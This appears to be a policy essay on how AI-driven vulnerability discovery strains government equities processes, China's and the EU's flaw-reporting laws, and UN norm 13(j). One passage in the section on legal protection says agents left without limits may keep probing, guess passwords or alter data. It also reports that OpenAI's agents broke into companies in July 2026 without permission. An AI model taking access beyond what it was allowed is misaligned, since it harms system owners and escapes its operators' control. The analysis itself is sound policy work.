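Pressure to revise the 2017 charter grew during 2026. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI is finding so many vulnerabilities. Daniel oversaw an earlier version of the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. The security company Rapid7 also asked for updates to the process in a paper it presented to the White House in June, according to its *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026).

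Section 710 of a Senate bill would direct the head of the NSA to evaluate whether the process is sufficient for "identifying AI vulnerabilities" and to report to Congress, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That phrase seems to mean flaws in AI systems more than flaws that AI systems find, so the NSA could carry out the review without addressing the problem of volume. The NSA would also be assessing a process in which it is the secretariat and a major user.

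### What AI changes in the argument

AI weakens the case for secrecy if it leads other people to the same flaws sooner. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that individual zero-days may lose strategic value for this reason. The repeated discoveries of the PHP flaw support that view. But nobody has published a rediscovery rate for the flaws that states keep, which are probably not typical. Agencies want ways into phones and network equipment whose code experts have already searched thoroughly, and restricted models still had an advantage on such code in November. An agency with the best model could reasonably expect to be the only one that knows about some of the flaws it finds, at least until the next downloadable model appears.

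Ofonagoro reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies could use AI to find and fix so many flaws in their own products that agencies run short of exploits. If Green is right, agencies might keep fewer flaws secret overall, but each remaining flaw would be more valuable to them, and they would argue harder for keeping it.

Slow repair gives officials a reason not to report a flaw. By November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Publication also alerts attackers. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who built a working exploit within nine hours of a disclosure. But an agency is more likely to be interested in flaws in Windows or a popular phone than in a volunteer project, and Mosk found no slowdown in repairs at the large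 vendors. Even when repair is slow, a private report does users little harm unless it leaks.

Rivals may also keep the flaws they find. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) treats zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. A country that reported all its flaws would have fewer ways to attack, but reporting can help its defence. If a rival holds the same flaw, reporting it takes it away from both countries, and if the rival holds different ones, keeping this flaw does nothing to stop their use. The more AI leads countries to the same flaws, the more often a report will take one away from a rival.

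Cheap discovery weakens the case for large stockpiles. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost roughly $1,270 per validated flaw, including the patch, and at that price there seems little point in storing hundreds of them. IAPS suggests that states with enough computing power could search a target's particular software when they need to, instead of maintaining a fixed inventory. However, breaking into a modern phone can take several flaws used in sequence and tested until they work reliably, and a search begun only when a flaw is needed may fail. This leaves some case for keeping a few well-tested exploits, but very little for storing large numbers of flaws that have not been developed into exploits.

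### One decision worked through

A small calculation shows how these arguments interact. Suppose a year's use of a flaw is worth 10 points to an agency (*B*), and the public suffers 100 points of harm on average (*H*) if somebody else finds it while it is still open. That average includes honest finders, who do no harm. Let *r* be the chance of rediscovery within the year, and *f* the chance that a report leads to a fix that users install in time. All the values are invented except the old rediscovery rate, which comes from RAND.

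If the agency keeps the flaw, it expects *B* − *rH*. If it reports the flaw, it loses the benefit, and the public is still at risk if no fix arrives in time, so the expected result is −(1 − *f*)*rH*. Keeping is better only if

*B* > *f* × *r* × *H*

The right-hand side is the harm that the report prevents.

| Situation | Benefit lost by reporting | Harm prevented by reporting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
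| Old rediscovery rate (5.7%), 60% chance of a timely fix | 10 | 3.4 | Keep |
| Tenfold rate (44% within a year), 60% chance of a fix | 10 | 26.4 | Report |
| Tenfold rate, 12% chance of a fix | 10 | 5.3 | Keep |
| Old rate, 60% chance of a fix, harm of 1,000 | 10 | 34.2 | Report |

With these values, the decision depends on the rediscovery rate. At the old rate, even a guaranteed fix would prevent only 5.7 points of harm, so no improvement in repair would justify reporting. At ten times that rate, reporting is better whenever the chance of a timely fix is above about 23%.

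The last row describes a case closer to EternalBlue. When the harm is very large, reporting is right even if rediscovery is unlikely. With a 60% chance of a fix, reporting becomes the better choice at a harm of about 290 points. The calculation also leaves out theft, which makes keeping a flaw riskier at any rediscovery rate.

Rediscovery also reduces the benefit of keeping the flaw, because an honest finder may get it fixed. At the tenfold rate, the agency would have the flaw to itself for about 76% of the year on average. If its benefit fell in proportion, from 10 points to 7.6, reporting would be better than keeping the flaw once the chance of a fix reached about 17%.

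An agency that reports one flaw and then keeps a new one has only replaced the old risk with a similar one. Being able to find another flaw helps if the agency needs access for just a few days and searches only then. If such a search counted as a loss of 2 points, the agency would lose 2 points by reporting instead of 10, and the 3.4 points of harm prevented in the first row would be enough to justify reporting.

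The government also has some control over the chance of a fix. If a board is inclined to keep a flaw because a volunteer project would never repair it, the agency can write the patch, test it and pay for the maintainer's time. In the third row, raising the chance of a fix from 12% to 60% would prevent another 21 points of harm. A state should try to speed up repairs before using slow repairs as an argument for secrecy.

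### A committee facing thousands of findings

In May 2026 members of Congress wrote to the national cyber director that advanced AI could find flaws at a scale that existing processes "are not equipped to handle". The letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), asks for a plan to coordinate large numbers of disclosures. The Equities Review Board would have a similar problem. If agencies submitted 1,000 flaws a year and the board spent ten minutes on each, every monthly meeting would last almost 14 hours, not counting the annual reviews of flaws it had already kept. Members could handle uncontested cases in bulk, but the experts at each agency would still have only five business days to form an opinion on each new flaw.

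The usual answer to such a load is to set rules for the ordinary cases and keep the committee for the difficult ones. The rules might look like this:

1. If a flaw came from an outside finder in confidence, the agency makes sure the maintainer knows and never uses it.
2. If a downloadable model can find the flaw from an ordinary request, the agency reports it at once.
3. If no agency has asked to use the flaw for a specific purpose within 30 days, it goes to the maintainer.
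4. Any other flaw goes to the board. Permission to keep it lapses after 90 days, or when a stronger model becomes available, unless the board renews it.

If these rules settled 950 of the 1,000 cases, the board would have about four new cases to discuss at each meeting. The rules would also shift the burden to the agencies, because a flaw would be disclosed unless an agency asked to keep it. An inspector could check a random sample of the automatic decisions.

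Reporting rules would create problems too. An agency that sent 950 raw findings to maintainers would only lengthen their queues, so it should prepare its reports as carefully as any other finder should. A foreign intelligence service might also infer what the agency had been searching from a long run of reports about one product. Sending the reports through a civilian agency or an outside coordinator would partly hide this.

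Review is harder if an agency's AI system can find a flaw and use it a day later, because the operation may be over before the other agencies' five days have passed. An agency could also leave findings unconfirmed to claim it doesn't know about them. So the rules should apply from the moment a system produces a working proof, and agencies should have to log every flaw they use, including those found for a single operation.

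### What is known about states' own searches

The public evidence is mainly about the United States, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. In April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview even though the Defense Department was trying to cut off Anthropic, the model's supplier. It was unclear how the agency was using the model. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the NSA tested it on Microsoft software and was impressed by its speed.

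In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) treats the use of Mythos in offensive missions as unconfirmed, while Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* reports that the NSA is "apparently" using it this way. The agency's search of Microsoft's code doesn't show whether it is, because the search is the same whether the agency then reports the flaws to Microsoft or keeps them secret.

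CISA, whose job is defence, had no access to Mythos in late April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It had also lost more than a third of its workforce. Levy's argument depends on defenders having a say, and a defender who can't run the model will struggle to challenge an attacker's estimate of how soon others will discover a flaw.

The government has since sought wider access. An executive order in early June told departments to develop classified tests of AI cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026). A House bill would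 pay for more access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, ExecutiveGov reports.

No public document shows that any state has a stockpile of AI-found flaws, let alone how large it is, so anything further is inference. Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that it expects other zero-days developed with AI to be in use already, but that expectation is about attackers in general. It would be surprising if an agency with months of access to Mythos had found nothing it wanted to keep. The same is true of China, whose best downloadable models were close to Mythos at building browser exploits by August. But the ability to find flaws doesn't show how many a state has kept.

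### The flaws that AI companies hold

A company, Anthropic, holds the largest known collection of unrepaired flaws. In April more than 99% of Mythos's findings were still under embargo, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. By November Anthropic had about 8,500 findings that were either valid but unreported, or reported with no known patch. Even allowing for duplicates and mistakes, that is far more than the roughly 200 exploits in the private collection RAND studied, although turning a finding into a reliable exploit takes further work.

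The easiest way for a government to obtain such findings is to ask for them. Under the June order, the White House created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies can share flaws found by advanced AI models, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The Treasury and other departments manage it. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the clearinghouse might help organisations decide what to patch first.

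The government can also pressure AI companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used power to direct Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). That order concerned access to a model, and there is no public sign that the government has demanded a company's unreported findings. It may not need to, because an agency that can run the same model on the same code will find many of the same flaws. Foreign intelligence services without access to the model have an obvious reason to try to steal a company's unreported findings.

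If a US agency received an embargoed finding, the charter's wording on obtaining knowledge would seem to bring it into the equities process, unless an agreement with the company excluded it. Neither result would reassure the finder. Britain has a clearer rule for flaws reported by outsiders. The NCSC keeps them out of GCHQ's equities process, according to SecurityWeek. Gold Eagle needs an equally clear public promise, because companies will share less if they suspect the recipient might use what they send.

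### Whether keeping a flaw breaches norm 13(j)

On the narrow reading of the norm, a state may keep a flaw it found itself. The American and British processes are examples of the decision procedures the 2021 experts suggested, and the two governments arguably go further than the guidance requires by publishing their rules.

Under the narrow reading, a state can defend keeping flaws it discovers itself, but it can't easily defend keeping those that others report to it in confidence. A government that exploited reports from researchers or companies would discourage the reporting it is supposed to encourage under the norm. A finder who expects this will report to nobody, or only to parties abroad.

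Under the wider reading, which rests on the norm's purpose, the rediscovery rate becomes part of the legal and diplomatic argument. A secret flaw adds little to the threat if nobody else is likely to find it for years and the agency can keep it safe, but one that a downloadable model finds in an afternoon threatens everyone who runs the software. A small number of carefully reviewed secrets might therefore be compatible with the norm, while a large stockpile of easily found flaws would not be. AI increases the number of flaws that are easily found, though the norm's text stays the same.

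The narrow reading still fits the text better, and governments known to keep flaws joined the consensus in 2015. But that reading leaves open what the second half of the norm requires. An agency that keeps a flaw often knows how to protect its own computers against it. If that protection counts as an "available" remedy, the state should share it, even while keeping the flaw secret. Officials could reply that a remedy only the agency knows about isn't available, and that publishing it would reveal the flaw.

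That reply is sometimes correct, but general advice need not reveal a specific flaw. In September 2016 Microsoft was already urging customers to stop using the old version of Windows file sharing that EternalBlue attacked. The NSA could have repeated that advice to hospitals and ministries without mentioning its exploit.

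## When a state requires flaws to be reported to it

A state can also learn of flaws by making companies report the ones they know about. China has done this since September 2021 and the European Union since September 2026. Under both laws, officials receive details of flaws that may not have a fix yet. China's law covers any flaw in a company's products, while the EU's covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

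### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules in July 2021. The stated aims are unremarkable. Suppliers are to patch flaws, release details in good time and help users take precautions (Mok, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, 2021). Intrinsec's *China* (2024), an article-by-article account, lists several duties that would fit any ordinary disclosure policy. For example, companies must keep a channel open for reports and store records of them for six months, and the rules encourage them to reward finders.

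Article 7, the unusual part, requires a company that discovers or hears of a flaw in its product to check it, assess how serious it is, and report it to the government within two days. The report covers the flaw's technical features, the threat it poses and its impact. The two days run from when the company learns of the flaw, so officials will usually have the report well before a patch exists.

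Accounts of the rules disagree about who receives these reports. Intrinsec names a database linked to the Ministry of State Security, one of China's intelligence agencies. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* names the industry ministry, as does Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide that treats the duty as current law. The recipient is more likely to be the industry ministry, since most accounts name it.

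It is also unclear how far the duty extends beyond suppliers. Chambers applies the duty to network operators. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that Alibaba uses but doesn't maintain. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) infers from this case that researchers must apparently report flaws in other companies' code too. A cautious Chinese company would presumably report every flaw it finds.

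Article 9 bars finders from publishing a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it. If they think users need an earlier warning, they must assess the flaw with the supplier and report to the industry and public security ministries, which decide whether to allow one. Finders may not publish working exploit code or exaggerate the danger, and during major national events they need the public security ministry's consent to publish details. They also may not give unpublished information about a flaw to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

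A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but may not tell CERT/CC or a colleague in Berlin. A team in China also could not adopt Project Zero's practice of publishing on a fixed day whether or not a fix exists, so finders there have few ways to hurry a slow vendor. Herpig, in a paper for Interface, advises governments not to prohibit the reporting of vulnerabilities. China allows reporting to the vendor, which is the most important route, but prohibits most others.

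### Whether the reports reach intelligence services

Cary and Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports go. The industry ministry's platform must share them with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, the national response team. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners can read the reports. Those partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

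This shows that intelligence officers can obtain the reports, though not which ones they have used. The evidence that they have used any is more circumstantial. Microsoft recorded more zero-day attacks by China-based groups in 2022 and called the new rules a "likely" cause, but Cary and Del Rosso themselves caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, asserts outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

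Much of the other evidence concerns flaws that reached the state by different routes. The Ministry of State Security has its own database, which receives at least 1,955 flaws a year from 151 security companies, at least 141 of them critical. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the rewards for contributors, including money, honorary titles and preferential access to government contracts. In 2017, the firm found signs that the ministry was withholding critical flaws from publication so that hackers could use them.

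Files leaked from the Chinese contractor i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A state that makes such an effort to collect flaws is unlikely to ignore those that companies must report under the 2021 duty, though this evidence doesn't prove what happens to those reports.

Changes in the public databases are harder to interpret. After the rules took effect, CNCERT/CC's database published fewer flaws, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial control systems. Intrinsec suspects strategic use of the missing flaws. Cary and Del Rosso say CNCERT/CC was probably waiting for patches, as one would expect from the rules on publication. Mosk found no change in Chinese firms' disclosures around April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

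### What the European law requires

The reporting duty in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. It applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, including products sold before that date. It also covers products they no longer support, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. That could help with old routers, since a manufacturer that will never repair one must still report an attack on it.

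A manufacturer must report a flaw once it becomes aware of "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A working exploit in a laboratory isn't enough. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the European Commission's view, awareness begins when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. A customer's complaint or a news story can prompt that assessment. The manufacturer then has three deadlines:

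1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning that lists the member states where it knows the product is available.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what it has done about them, and what users can do.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report with the severity, details of the remedy and anything it knows about the attacker.

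The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it fails to do so in time, the national response team may tell them instead.

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the response team of one member state, normally the state where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. A company based outside the EU usually reports in the country of its authorised representative or main importer. The receiving team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and gives market regulators the information they need for enforcement.

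The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) lets the team that receives a report delay passing it to other teams if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, handling restrictions can't contain those risks, and one of four conditions applies. The conditions are that the manufacturer expects a remedy within 72 hours, the report contains enough to build an exploit, the team can give the other teams enough information to protect users without the full report, or the team is an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure whose parties haven't yet agreed to share. The team can also withhold a report from a counterpart that attackers have broken into or that can't keep reports confidential.

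A manufacturer can separately ask to limit what ENISA sees, for example because wider sharing would harm a member state's "essential interests". *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) notes that the response team decides whether to accept the request, and that making one does not pause the deadlines.

Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform opened on the day the duty began. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, explains that the first version works only in English and that companies have to enter each report by hand because other software can't connect to it. Its countdown can show a report as overdue before 72 hours have passed. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports. The organisations that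 support open-source projects have no reporting duty until December 2027. ENISA's first analysis of trends in the reports isn't due until September 2028, so it is too early to tell whether the system gets warnings to users sooner.

In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission suggested a single mechanism for all the cybersecurity incident reports that EU law requires. Companies would no longer have to report the same attack several times under different laws.

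### Who sees an unfixed flaw, and what they may do with it

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that companies must report | All flaws in their products | Flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| First deadline | 2 days after learning of the flaw | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation |
| Before a fix exists? | Usually | Often, for zero-days |
| Who receives the details | Industry ministry, police ministry, CNCERT/CC and its partners | One national response team and ENISA, then teams where the product is sold |
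| Limits on publication by finders | Yes | None in the reporting articles |
| Limits on use by the state | A general ban on using flaws to endanger networks | Need-to-know access to unfixed flaws |

The most important difference is which flaws companies must report. If attackers are already using a flaw, a response team can warn hospitals or suggest a workaround. If nobody is known to be using it, a public warning might prompt an attack. Officials could still quietly protect their own power grid, but the same report could help an intelligence agency break into another country's.

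Neither law reliably prevents that use. China's general ban has evidently not kept the reports away from the Ministry of State Security. The European articles on reporting restrict information about unfixed flaws to people with a need to know, but do not explicitly exclude intelligence agencies. A member state could also place its response team close to its intelligence agency, as Britain did by putting its defensive cyber centre inside GCHQ.

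American rules contain a more precise safeguard. A 2020 directive from CISA, listed in HackerOne's policy map, forbids federal civilian agencies from sending flaws reported under their disclosure policies to the equities process or anything similar. A similar ban in the European law would not hinder defenders and would reassure companies that their reports will be used only for defence.

### Central stores as a target and a temptation

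The main objection to both systems is that a central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for thieves and tempts the government that holds it to exploit the flaws itself. The theft of EternalBlue from the NSA shows how much damage one stolen exploit can do. The European Commission accepts that in rare cases a report could contain enough detail to build an exploit without further research.

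Defenders of the European system can reply that response teams cannot protect anyone from an attack they don't know about, and that the platform will never hold many unfixed flaws. Google counted about 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026. Mosk cites research that found such flaws stay unpatched for an average of 34 days after someone detects an attack. If the European duty covered every one, the platform would hold about 12 unfixed flaws at a time. Even if Google missed nine out of ten, the platform would hold only about 120, all already known to at least one attacker.

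The same reply doesn't work for China. Suppose companies there reported 30 flaws a day, about a tenth of the world's new CVE records, and took 60 days to fix each one. The ministry would have reports of about 1,800 unfixed flaws at any time, most of them presumably unknown to attackers. These figures are invented, but any duty to report every flaw produces a far larger and more valuable collection than a duty to report only exploited ones.

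Even a small store of reports needs protection, especially when copies go to response teams across the EU. AISLE (2026), the company whose researcher found curl's password mix-up, said it used AI to review the platform's code before launch. The law lets teams stop sharing through the platform if it is compromised, which limits further losses but can't recover reports that someone has already copied.

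### An AI developer's 2,000 flaws under both laws

Suppose an American AI developer finds 2,000 real flaws in products sold in both China and the EU, and reports each one privately to the product's vendor. As far as anyone knows, nobody is exploiting them.

In the EU, these reports create no duty to notify anyone, because the developer isn't the manufacturer and its own test exploits don't count as attacks. If attackers later exploit 1% of the flaws, about the usual share for those found by AI, the vendors will have to report 20 of them. Each flaw requires up to three submissions, so the vendors would file up to 60 forms, which people could manage even by hand.

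Under China's rules, the vendors would have to send the industry ministry 2,000 reports, each within two days of hearing from the developer. Details of the developer's findings could then be in a Chinese government database weeks before users had a fix, even though the developer had sent nothing to China. This assumes that every foreign vendor with business in China complies in full, which outsiders can't check.

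The two-day limit also works poorly when AI produces many findings together. If a vendor can assess five reports a day and receives 45 at once, it will have assessed ten by the deadline. It then has to report the other 35 late or unchecked, and some of those will be ordinary bugs. The ministry's staff would have to sort the unchecked reports, unless they also use AI.

Only the vendors can repair the flaws. Until they do, Chinese officials could protect their own networks or pass the flaws to state hackers. European teams could act on the 20 exploited flaws but probably wouldn't know about the other 1,980. An AI developer can't exempt a vendor from Chinese law, but it can shorten the dangerous period before a repair by sending a tested patch with each report. Patches are most useful for flaws an intelligence agency would value, such as those in phones and network equipment.

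A Chinese AI developer with the same 2,000 findings could tell each foreign vendor directly. But it could not hire a firm abroad to check the findings first, as Anthropic does, or ask a foreign coordinator for help when a vendor failed to reply.

### Legal protection for researchers and for people who run AI agents

A duty on companies to report flaws does little to protect the people who find them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase anyone's liability, and a volunteer who reports a flaw takes on no extra obligations. But the authorities can still prosecute crimes, so any protection for a researcher who broke into a system to find a flaw has to come from national law.

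Protection for people who report flaws varies a good deal by country. A 2024 Chilean law requires the national cybersecurity agency to keep a reporter's identity secret unless the reporter expressly agrees to reveal it. US federal agencies must promise not to pursue legal action over research that follows their policies, and they may not restrict testing to vetted people or American citizens. The Chinese provisions in HackerOne's map encourage finders to report and companies to reward them, but don't offer finders immunity.

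These rules were evidently written with human researchers in mind. This makes little difference for many AI searches, because an agent that reads downloaded open-source code on its operator's own computer doesn't enter someone else's system. It becomes a problem when someone points an agent at a live website or a company's network.

An agent could easily break Lithuania's conditions and lose its operator the protection. If left running for a week, it would miss the 24-hour deadline for reporting results on the second day. The law also forbids carrying on after finding a flaw, guessing passwords and altering data. An agent would typically carry on in order to build a proof, and it might do the other two if nobody had told it not to. In France, an operator could lose the protection if its agent automatically sent even one e-mail to the vendor instead of the national agency.

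An operator who builds limits into an agent, keeps full logs and can stop it at any time has a fair claim to be acting in good faith. Someone who releases an agent onto the internet without limits has a much weaker claim. Most safe harbours depend on permission, which the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 had not given. The sensible rule is to treat an agent's actions as its operator's. Careful researchers would then keep their protection when they use AI, and nobody could escape responsibility for a break-in by blaming the software.

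## Judging whether a state meets the norm, and proposals to change it

China and the European Union could each say that its reporting law encourages responsible reporting under norm 13(j). Because the two laws treat unfixed flaws so differently, outsiders need a way to judge whether a state's conduct serves the norm. Vanuatu raised this in July 2026, at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity. According to the UN transcript of the debate on norms, Vanuatu asked what the eleven norms require in practice and "how do we know they are being met".

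### What states report about themselves

The UN has a draft tool for this, the Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions, meant to help states carry out the norms. In July 2025 the working group that preceded the Global Mechanism considered adopting it. Russia and Iran objected that states had not fully discussed it, and the group's final report provides only for further discussion, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. A year later the Pacific states, the EU, South Korea and many others wanted to finish the checklist or start using it. Israel wanted to revisit it and redraft it where necessary, and Iran wanted any negotiations on it to run alongside a process for writing new norms.

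Even a finished checklist would record only what a state says about itself. Kiribati noted that a list of tasks also doesn't show a small state how to do them or how to pay for the work.

The EU has gone furthest in describing its own record. Before the July session it submitted a paper that follows the 2021 expert guidance and lists the laws, policies and networks that put each of the eleven norms into practice. *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records that the EU presented the paper on 21 July on behalf of its members and several candidate countries. The Netherlands called the paper a "perfect example" of voluntary self-reporting. Canada has published a similar survey on a UN research institute's website.

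The EU's own example from the paper shows that such reporting leaves out how well agencies have done. For norm 13(b), on weighing the evidence after an incident, the EU named its cybersecurity agencies and explained how they work together. The paper is also unlikely to cover secret flaws, because national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties. The EU says it will add more about individual members.

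### Six checks an outsider could apply

An outsider can turn the norm and the 2021 guidance into a short list of checks.

| Check | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A published disclosure policy | The text, the reporting address and any promised reply times | Whether staff follow it, and how many reports get no answer |
| Legal protection for researchers | The statute, its conditions and any court cases | Private threats, and research that nobody dared to start |
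| A published equities process | The rules, who decides, and sometimes how many flaws the state disclosed | How many flaws the state keeps, and how old and dangerous they are |
| A working national contact | Whether somebody answers, and how quickly | Who else in the government reads the reports |
| Public advisories on remedies | How soon they appear, and whether they list the affected versions | Whether the people who need them act on them |
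| Support for maintainers | Budgets, grants and the projects that receive them | How many hours of repair the money bought |

Public advisories have the firmest basis in the norm's text, and support for maintainers has the weakest. Maintainer support still belongs on the list, because reports only lengthen the queues if no one fixes the flaws.

The national contact is the easiest part of the norm to test. A researcher can send a harmless question on a Friday afternoon and time the reply. Membership of FIRST, the international association of response teams, gives a rougher indication. FIRST told the July session for outside organisations that it had 874 member teams in 118 countries, according to the United Nations transcript. About 75 of the UN's 193 members therefore have no team in FIRST, though a country can have a good team that never joined.

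In July, Albania said that its coordinated disclosure policy, response teams and channels to operators of critical systems "directly support" norm 13(j). An outsider could confirm most of that, but Albania didn't say how many reports it had received, how many had led to a fix, or whether any of its agencies keep flaws secret.

### The number of retained flaws

Outsiders know least about the flaws a state retains instead of disclosing, yet AI could change retention more than any other part of a state's behaviour. The public American figures cover only disclosed flaws. Adding the percentage disclosed would help little, because it can stay the same while the number retained grows. An agency that discloses 90% of the flaws it reviews retains ten if it reviews 100 a year, but 500 if AI raises the number reviewed to 5,000.

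A more useful report would give the number of flaws held at the end of the year, in broad bands, and the number held for more than twelve months. An inspector with full access would sign it, and in Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner could confirm the total. Although officials would probably object that any count helps an adversary, a band such as "100 to 499" reveals nothing about which products are affected. The report should count bought hacking tools separately, since an inspector may not be able to tell which flaws they use.

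### Passing every check while the flaws stay open

A state could pass all six checks while most reported flaws remain unfixed. Its national coordinator might receive 1,000 valid reports in a year and forward each to the right maintainer within a day. If maintainers fix 12% of them, the share of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects that had been fixed by November, 880 flaws stay open. If three-quarters of users install each of the 120 fixes, a typical user is protected against about 90 of the 1,000 flaws. The state's intelligence agency could also keep another 50 flaws secret while following its published procedure.

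Conversely, a small island state might fail most of the checks without making anyone less safe, because it writes little software and keeps no flaws secret.

Measures of results would correct for this, though each can mislead. The average time to fix a flaw leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. If maintainers receive 100 reports, fix ten of them in 14 days each and never touch the rest, the average is still 14 days. The share of reports fixed within 90 days is 10%, which gives a truer picture. Maintainers could improve that figure by closing difficult reports as "won't fix", so those need a separate count.

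The average age of unpatched flaws captures what the average time leaves out, but it falls when many new reports arrive. Suppose 100 flaws have been open for 300 days and 300 new ones arrive. Ten days later the average age is 85 days, although the backlog has quadrupled. A better measure is the number of flaws open for more than 90 days. That number would stay at 100 at first and rise to 400 if the new flaws also stayed open for more than 90 days.

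The share of users who have installed a fix is the measure closest to the norm's purpose, but it is also the hardest to measure accurately. Vendors whose products check for updates automatically often know this share but seldom publish it. Outsiders can scan the internet for old versions, but they miss machines behind firewalls. They may also count a fixed machine as vulnerable if the software's distributor copied the fix into an older release without changing the main version number. Attackers could use country-by-country figures to decide where to look, so these should be published late or combined into regional figures.

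All these measures depend partly on people whom no government controls. curl's lead developer lives in Sweden, but a slow repair to curl would be very weak evidence about Swedish policy. It is fair to judge a state on how quickly its ministries and public hospitals install urgent fixes, how long its coordinator holds a report, and how long its agencies keep flaws secret. A neutral body such as FIRST could publish the wider, worldwide figures. Any table that rewards a small backlog should also show how many reports came in, since the easiest way to shrink a backlog is to discourage reporting.

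### What states said in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the working group considered adding norm 13(j) to its confidence-building measures, practical steps to reduce suspicion between states. El Salvador supported the idea. The Netherlands asked why this norm should be singled out, Israel said states had never discussed the idea in substance, and the EU also opposed it. According to Digital Watch, the final report left it out. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, now chairs the Global Mechanism, but she needs everyone's agreement in that role, so she can't easily promote a proposal from her own country.

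Disclosure came up only briefly in the norms debate of July 2026. Italy said that states should promote coordinated disclosure and "clear legal safeguards for good-faith security researchers". Costa Rica listed responsible disclosure among the policies that should follow from the norms, and Albania encouraged all states to support it. None of the three mentioned AI in that debate.

States had discussed AI under a different heading, existing and potential threats. Italy warned that AI finds flaws and produces exploits at a pace "incompatible with traditional cyber response". Switzerland said that current models overwhelm many software providers, especially open-source maintainers, according to the United Nations transcript of the first afternoon. Germany described the same strain the next morning. So some governments knew about the repair problem, but they treated it as a threat and didn't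 connect it with the norm on reporting. Switzerland came closest to making that connection, and it concluded that the existing norms are broad enough.

The larger argument was about whether to write new norms at all. China wanted them on four subjects: AI's effect on cybersecurity, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. On AI, it spoke of a "barrier" for the most advanced models. Iran asked the chair to compile all the proposals into a single draft. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in an online meeting beforehand.

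Russia also asked for a discussion of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a product. It says developers build them for intelligence agencies. Reporting a backdoor to the developer achieves little if the developer put it there. The subject fits better under norm 13(i), on supply chains.

South Korea put existing commitments ahead of new norms "at this stage", and Tonga, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, prioritized the eleven norms already agreed. Japan called steady implementation a first step, and Canada wanted to apply the norms to real situations. In the debate on threats, the United States said more bluntly that the United Nations forum would not succeed by "searching for gaps that do not exist", according to that morning's transcript. Singapore argued that states can identify gaps only after they have built the capacity to carry out the existing norms. Brazil thought there was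 room both to carry out existing norms and to develop new ones if everyone agreed.

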